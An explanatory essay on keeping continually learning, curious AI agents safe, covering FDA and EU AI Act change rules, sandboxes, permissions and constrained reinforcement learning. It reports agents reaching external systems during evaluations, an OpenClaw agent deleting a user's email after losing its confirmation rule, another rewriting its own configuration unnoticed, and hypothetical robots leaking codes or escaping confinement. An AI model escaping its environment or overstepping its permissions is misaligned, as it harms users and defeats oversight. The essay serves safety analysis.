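Medical device makers have dealt with a narrower version of this problem. Significant changes to a device can require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is impractical for software that improves every few weeks. Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

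The FDA's guidance on AI for medical devices covers changes that people make and those that software makes automatically ("continuous learning"), according to the National Law Review. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission.

*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code contains two safeguards against drift. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the original should remain an acceptable version to go back to. And when manufacturers seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, they must compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan. This prevents a long series of small changes from becoming the baseline for the next product.

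The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Providers must assess these systems against the Act's requirements before selling them, and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, provided that the provider determined and assessed the changes in advance. Article 43(4) also requires the technical documentation to describe those changes. CERRE concludes that such a system may learn from its users as long as it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

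These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and education, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission must give them guidance on this, including a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe.

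Both sets of rules depend on a provider's ability to describe future changes, which is feasible for a device that recalibrates a risk score. But the makers of a curious robot can't list what it will learn, because they gave it a content-neutral drive so that they wouldn't have to. They could specify only what must stay the same, as with a monitor's fixed baseline, and the protection this gave would depend on how much they left open. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider who declared in advance that a robot "adapts to its owner's home" might have to reassess it very rarely.

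General-purpose agents fit the European rules less well, because they usually have no original assessment to use as a baseline. CERRE considers an agent with tools and planning abilities that starts contributing to a high-risk purpose that no operator deployed it for. An office assistant that taught itself to rank job applicants would be an example. The Act makes a company responsible when it changes a system's purpose, and CERRE thinks this rule poorly suits a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

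### The pressure not to wait

Outside regulated products, it is mostly up to the company whether to delay an update. Based on the published figures, a two-week delay would not have made much difference to Composer's users. In Cursor's comparison on live users, quality improved only slightly, although response times also fell by 10.3%. But Cursor doesn't report how much a single update contributes, and small gains can add up. A company that took two weeks to evaluate each update in full would release 26 a year, while a less careful rival released 1,752.

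The incentive to avoid pausing an agent's learning grows if the agent learns things that competitors can't buy. Mint describes a law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes, until it represents the combined judgement of the firm's best lawyers. A firm that paused this learning for two weeks at a time would fall behind one that didn't. The same model might also become very good at finding loopholes for criminals.

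The column's remedy is to hold whoever deploys such a model strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they took. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continued learning and would then be protected from liability, much as an electricity company isn't responsible for the wiring beyond the meter. Strict liability would give the law firm a reason to insist on testing. It works less well where the developer collects the data and issues the updates, as Cursor does, because the customer would be liable for changes it couldn't inspect or delay. Liability would more directly affect the decision to wait if it fell on whoever controls the updates.

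The FDA's plans give manufacturers a commercial reason to accept limits, since those that define their changes in advance can introduce them sooner than those that apply each time. A similar rule for curious agents would allow quick updates within tested limits and require a wait for anything beyond them. It would need an exception for emergencies, because repairs are updates too. If Cursor had needed two weeks to approve its correction for broken commands, Composer would have kept issuing them in the meantime. A company can avoid this by restoring a checkpoint that has already passed while it tests the repair, but the agent then loses what it has learned since that checkpoint, and the company has to explain the loss to its customers.

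## Whether restricted environments can keep a curious agent in bounds

Retraining and rollback can't undo the harm once a robot has given away a door code. Designers may be able to prevent that kind of harm by limiting what the agent can reach, much as they chose its surroundings in training. They could keep it in a closed simulated world, give it limited permissions in the real world, or let it move about freely but set rules for how it explores. They can also combine these methods. Researchers have mainly tested rules for exploration, using simulated robots with task rewards. The evidence on the other two methods is mostly proposals, arguments and reports about software agents.

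### Closed simulated worlds

A closed simulation preserves the conditions of training. Designers know what is in it, can restart it, and lose nothing when the agent breaks something. But a curious agent can run out of new things to explore in a closed world, as in the example of the test flat with 50 states.

Tests of self-evolving software agents suggest that learning can level off quickly. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five such agents repeat simple computer tasks inside isolated containers. The best learner, GenericAgent, used an average of about 199,000 tokens on its first attempt, 79,000 on its second and 64,000 on its third, so nearly 90% of the saving came from the first repetition. These agents had no curiosity reward, and token use is only a rough guide to what an agent has learned, but a reward for progress would probably have shrunk in a similar way.

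A restricted environment can still be large. The Absolute Zero model practised with only a program interpreter, and it could never have run out of programs to write. Formal mathematics is just as large. In such fields, designers can confine an agent for a long time while it keeps finding new things. The household robot is harder to confine because it needs to learn about people's homes, and a simulation contains only what its makers thought to include.

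In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) discuss open-ended search, in which a system keeps inventing new things without a fixed target. They expect many of the near-term risks to arise when agents move from simulation to reality. They suggest testing this move inexpensively by training the agent in a rough simulation, then transferring it to a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. As they acknowledge, the second simulation doesn't fully represent reality, so an agent could pass the test and still fail after deployment.

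Anything the agent produces also has to leave the simulation before anyone can benefit from it. If the agent designs a drug or writes a program, somebody must decide whether to use it outside. Designers then need to control what leaves the simulation as well as what the agent does inside, and they can control what leaves only if they understand it.

A restricted environment also works only if the agent cannot get out of it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents had reached external systems. Several of these cases happened during evaluations, when a model's weights normally stay fixed, and at least one happened during a training run, when they change. Boundaries around today's agents can therefore fail whether or not the agents are learning.

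### Limited permissions in the real world

Permissions determine which files, accounts, rooms and devices an agent can use. Jiang and colleagues recommend enforcing them through the underlying computer system and a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's programs run. They don't want developers to rely only on safeguards inside the agent. A self-evolving agent condenses its experience into notes and strategies, sometimes badly, so it could damage its own safeguards in the process. Jiang and colleagues propose this approach for future work and did not test it.

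Two reported incidents involving OpenClaw, a software agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts, show why it matters where a limit is kept. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) cite them in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* as early signs of the problems they expect. In one, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that shortened it discarded this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. The user couldn't stop it remotely. If the email account itself had required the user's confirmation for deletions, the limit would still have applied after the agent lost the instruction.

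In the other incident, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Giving the agent read-only access to the file would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked one of the ways such agents learn.

Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent in an open environment will eventually meet a situation that none of its tools can handle, and will have to write a new one. Approving a list of tools is therefore not enough, and designers also need to restrict what any tool can affect, such as files, network connections and money.

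Harmless permissions can also become harmful in combination. A robot might need to read its owner's calendar to plan the cleaning, and to speak to visitors to accept parcels. With both permissions, it could tell a stranger when the house will be empty. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a curious agent is likely to try combinations that its makers never considered.

Permissions limit an agent's actions more easily than its learning. A robot that is not allowed to open the neighbours' door can still see someone type in the code. To stop it learning the code, its makers would have to restrict its camera, which it also needs for its work.

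Companies will often want to relax permissions as an agent improves. According to Jiang and colleagues, wider permissions let an agent learn more but also increase the risk from its changes to itself, and nobody has a principled method for deciding how much access to give it at each stage. OpenClaw's growth suggests that access can expand much faster than safety work. Sheth and colleagues cite reports that it passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills that users could add. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry.

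### Rules on exploration

The third method builds the limit into what the agent learns to do. In constrained reinforcement learning, also called safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward r_t at each step t and also incurs a cost c_t for anything its designers want to limit. It then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t]
subject to E[Σ γ^t · c_t] ≤ d

E means the average over all possible outcomes, and d is the highest average cost the designers will accept. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. For the household robot, r_t could include both the task reward and the curiosity reward, while c_t could be 1 whenever the robot breaks something.

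The limit d works differently from a fixed penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. If the robot loses 5 for each breakage but earns 10 for its first visit to a new state, it will accept a breakage to get there. Many constrained methods therefore use a penalty that rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below. This penalty would eventually outweigh the robot's curiosity, but only after enough breakages had pushed the average cost above d.

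If the method finds a true solution, the agent's average cost stays within d, but the agent can still occasionally do severe damage. Leaving the discount aside, a limit of d = 1 per day allows a robot to do damage worth 1 every day, or to do no damage for 99 days and damage worth 100 on the next.

Discounting also weakens limits on later breakages. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a breakage 1,000 steps from now counts for about 0.00004 as much as one now, so a limit checked only at the start would barely cover it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that avoids this by requiring the limit to hold from every state the agent might be in.

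The guarantee also assumes that c_t records every harm that matters and that the world keeps behaving as it did when the agent learned. Neither assumption is safe for a curious agent. c_t might record broken crockery but not a leaked door code, because the designers hadn't thought of it. And unless they tell the agent in advance what is harmful, it has to find out by doing some harm, and it will keep doing so as long as it keeps meeting new things.

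### What happens when the world changes

Most safe reinforcement learning assumes a fixed environment. Researchers have only recently begun to combine it with continual learning. In the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, Tomashevskiy (2026) calls the combination "one of the most challenging topics of research".

Coursey and colleagues tested how well existing methods work. They extended the definition to require an agent to stay within the cost limit on its current task and every earlier one, while performing earlier tasks almost as well as it once did. They chose abrupt changes, which they consider harder to handle than gradual ones, but made the problem easier by telling the agent when each change happened.

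Two of their simulated robots had to run under a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. The third was a robot arm that had to close a tap, press a button and shut a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping a coffee mug that stood in its way. The cost was the angle of the mug. The table shows the average results for the arm over five runs of four methods:

| Method | Tasks completed | Total cost |
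|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method with no cost limit | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO, which limits cost | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC, which penalises cost and protects earlier learning | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID, which limits cost with a self-adjusting penalty | 1% | 18,057 |

The costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the exact figures mean little, but the two methods that protected the mug best rarely finished the task. An arm that hardly reaches for anything is unlikely to knock a mug over, so a low cost may mean only that the arm learned very little. Low costs for the running robots were misleading in the same way, because a robot that runs badly doesn't break a speed limit.

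CPO came closest to combining success with safety, but it became less safe whenever the task changed. When the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, it tipped the mug much more, although the rule about the mug was the same. This happened again when the button task returned. Safe EWC, which uses elastic weight consolidation to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, avoided these increases but finished few tasks.

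Safe EWC's results also depended on where the researchers applied the penalty. Normally, the penalty reduces the agent's reward. In a test with one of the running robots, they instead added it directly to the error measure that training tries to reduce. The total cost rose from 393 to 6,423, exactly the figure for the version with no safety penalty, which shows that a rule can be in the training program without affecting what the agent learns.

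Coursey and colleagues conclude that current methods do not solve the problem. Their agents had task rewards, and someone else scheduled the changes they faced. A curious agent would cause many changes itself, and when the household robot first opened the garage, it would get no signal that a new task had begun. Coursey and colleagues also leave open how to enforce hard limits, which an agent must never break, such as a limit on giving away door codes.

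Sheth and colleagues suggest another kind of rule, which lets an agent explore only within a distance ε of behaviour that people already know to be safe. The protection this gives depends on whether the list of safe behaviours can grow. If the list is fixed at release, the agent never gets further than ε from what its makers tested, and it soon runs out of new things to try. If every behaviour that turns out well joins the list, the agent could be as far as 100ε from the original list after 100 additions. Its makers might reject its behaviour at that point even if they had approved each addition.

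### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues regard this tension between control and creativity as the central safety problem of open-ended AI. They compare two societies seeking the same technology. One funds basic research of every kind and lets scientists share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other. The free society makes faster progress but may publish instructions for making a biological weapon, while the controlled society is safer but may never develop the technology.

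Designers influence an open-ended system only indirectly. They choose its incentives and conditions, much as a regulator does for an economy, but can't specify the outcome. This kind of control has a mixed record. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, the toads caused an ecological disaster and failed to control it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test that designers could run safely, in which they copy a system partway through its development, let the copies continue separately, and see how much they diverge. If the copies of a curious agent diverged widely, its designers would have less reason to trust a forecast based on any one of them.

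Ecoffet and colleagues also propose measuring "selective discovery", the ability to find good solutions without ever trying a disastrous one. In a simple test, a simulated robot would have to find as many new ways of moving as possible without hitting a wall. They offer few confident recommendations, and they raise a possible drawback of tight limits. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet much of what people value, including justice and art, came from pursuing other things. An agent that could never go beyond its designers' incentives might miss something equally good. This is a reason to loosen the limits only if the designers have grounds to trust what the agent will pursue.

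Sheth and colleagues claim that a designer can improve any two of safety, novelty and speed only by giving up some of the third. A company that wanted a robot to make unusual discoveries safely would have to slow it down so that people could check each one. They argue for this trade-off from the nature of open-ended systems and do not measure it. A faster automated monitor might well improve safety without reducing speed or novelty, so the trade-off is more convincing for a system that already uses the best available checks. Sheth and colleagues would accept looser limits in art and games than in robotics or medicine, where a failure could be irreversible.

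A rule that once kept an agent safe may stop working as the agent gains skills and changes its surroundings. For example, a locked garage door contains a robot only until it learns to remove the hinges. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 paper that argues for building open-ended systems, says the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. It therefore recommends developing the systems and their safeguards together, and treats safety as part of the minimum specification.

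### Sandbox tests and years of new ideas

Designers might use a restricted environment only for a trial period and release the agent once it had behaved well. The definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues adopt shows what is wrong with this. Let M_t be what an observer knows after watching a system until time t, and let L be the observer's error in predicting something the system produces later. The system is novel if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* at which

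E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)]

where A is what the system produces at that time. In other words, an observer who stops learning at time t will eventually find the system's products harder to predict. A tester whose knowledge ends on the day of release is in that position. The definition also requires that a longer period of observation improve the predictions, which favours supervisors who keep watching.

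In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes supports running sandbox tests but has doubts about them for a similar reason. His example is an AI chief executive, which would be useless unless it could keep working things out in fields that nobody could list beforehand. A sandbox test shows only how it behaves with the ideas and options it has during the test. Byrnes compares its later changes to the way a person's goals and values change over decades. He has watched a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he has no idea what humanity will be like in the future.

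A longer test would help only partly. A year in a sandbox would show the robot's makers how it develops in its first year there. To learn what it would want after ten years in the world, they would have to let it make the discoveries it would make in those ten years, which would require a sandbox nearly as open as the world.

Supporters of restricted environments can answer that most useful work needs no such freedom. An agent that designs proteins, cleans up old code or chooses a factory site can explore solutions freely without access to anything else, so a closed world or a short list of permissions removes little of value. Its designers can also test it on the kind of problem it will work on and check many of its results before anyone acts on them.

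Byrnes takes this answer seriously but has two doubts. Designers would need a way to ensure that the agent applied its inventiveness only to the assigned problem, and never to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives, as people did with video games. Soares has argued that an agent good enough to make discoveries must think about its own thinking, which will lead it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees. He judges the step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed" and would want to know how the agent learned before forming a strong opinion.

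He also doubts how much narrow agents could accomplish. He thinks some of the worst dangers persist for reasons other than a lack of technical skill. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he believes risks disastrous leaks for little benefit, and an agent confined to technical problems would do nothing to change their minds. An agent that tried to persuade people would need its own judgement and much more freedom, so its designers would again have to trust it in situations they could not test.

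Curiosity makes it harder to confine an agent to a narrow subject, because a drive that rewards surprise regardless of content will reward the agent for leaving its subject whenever something outside it is more surprising. Designers of a protein-design agent could prevent most of this by giving it only proteins to explore. The makers of a household robot can restrict its tools and rooms, but it has to interact with the people it lives with to do its job, and they will keep surprising it.
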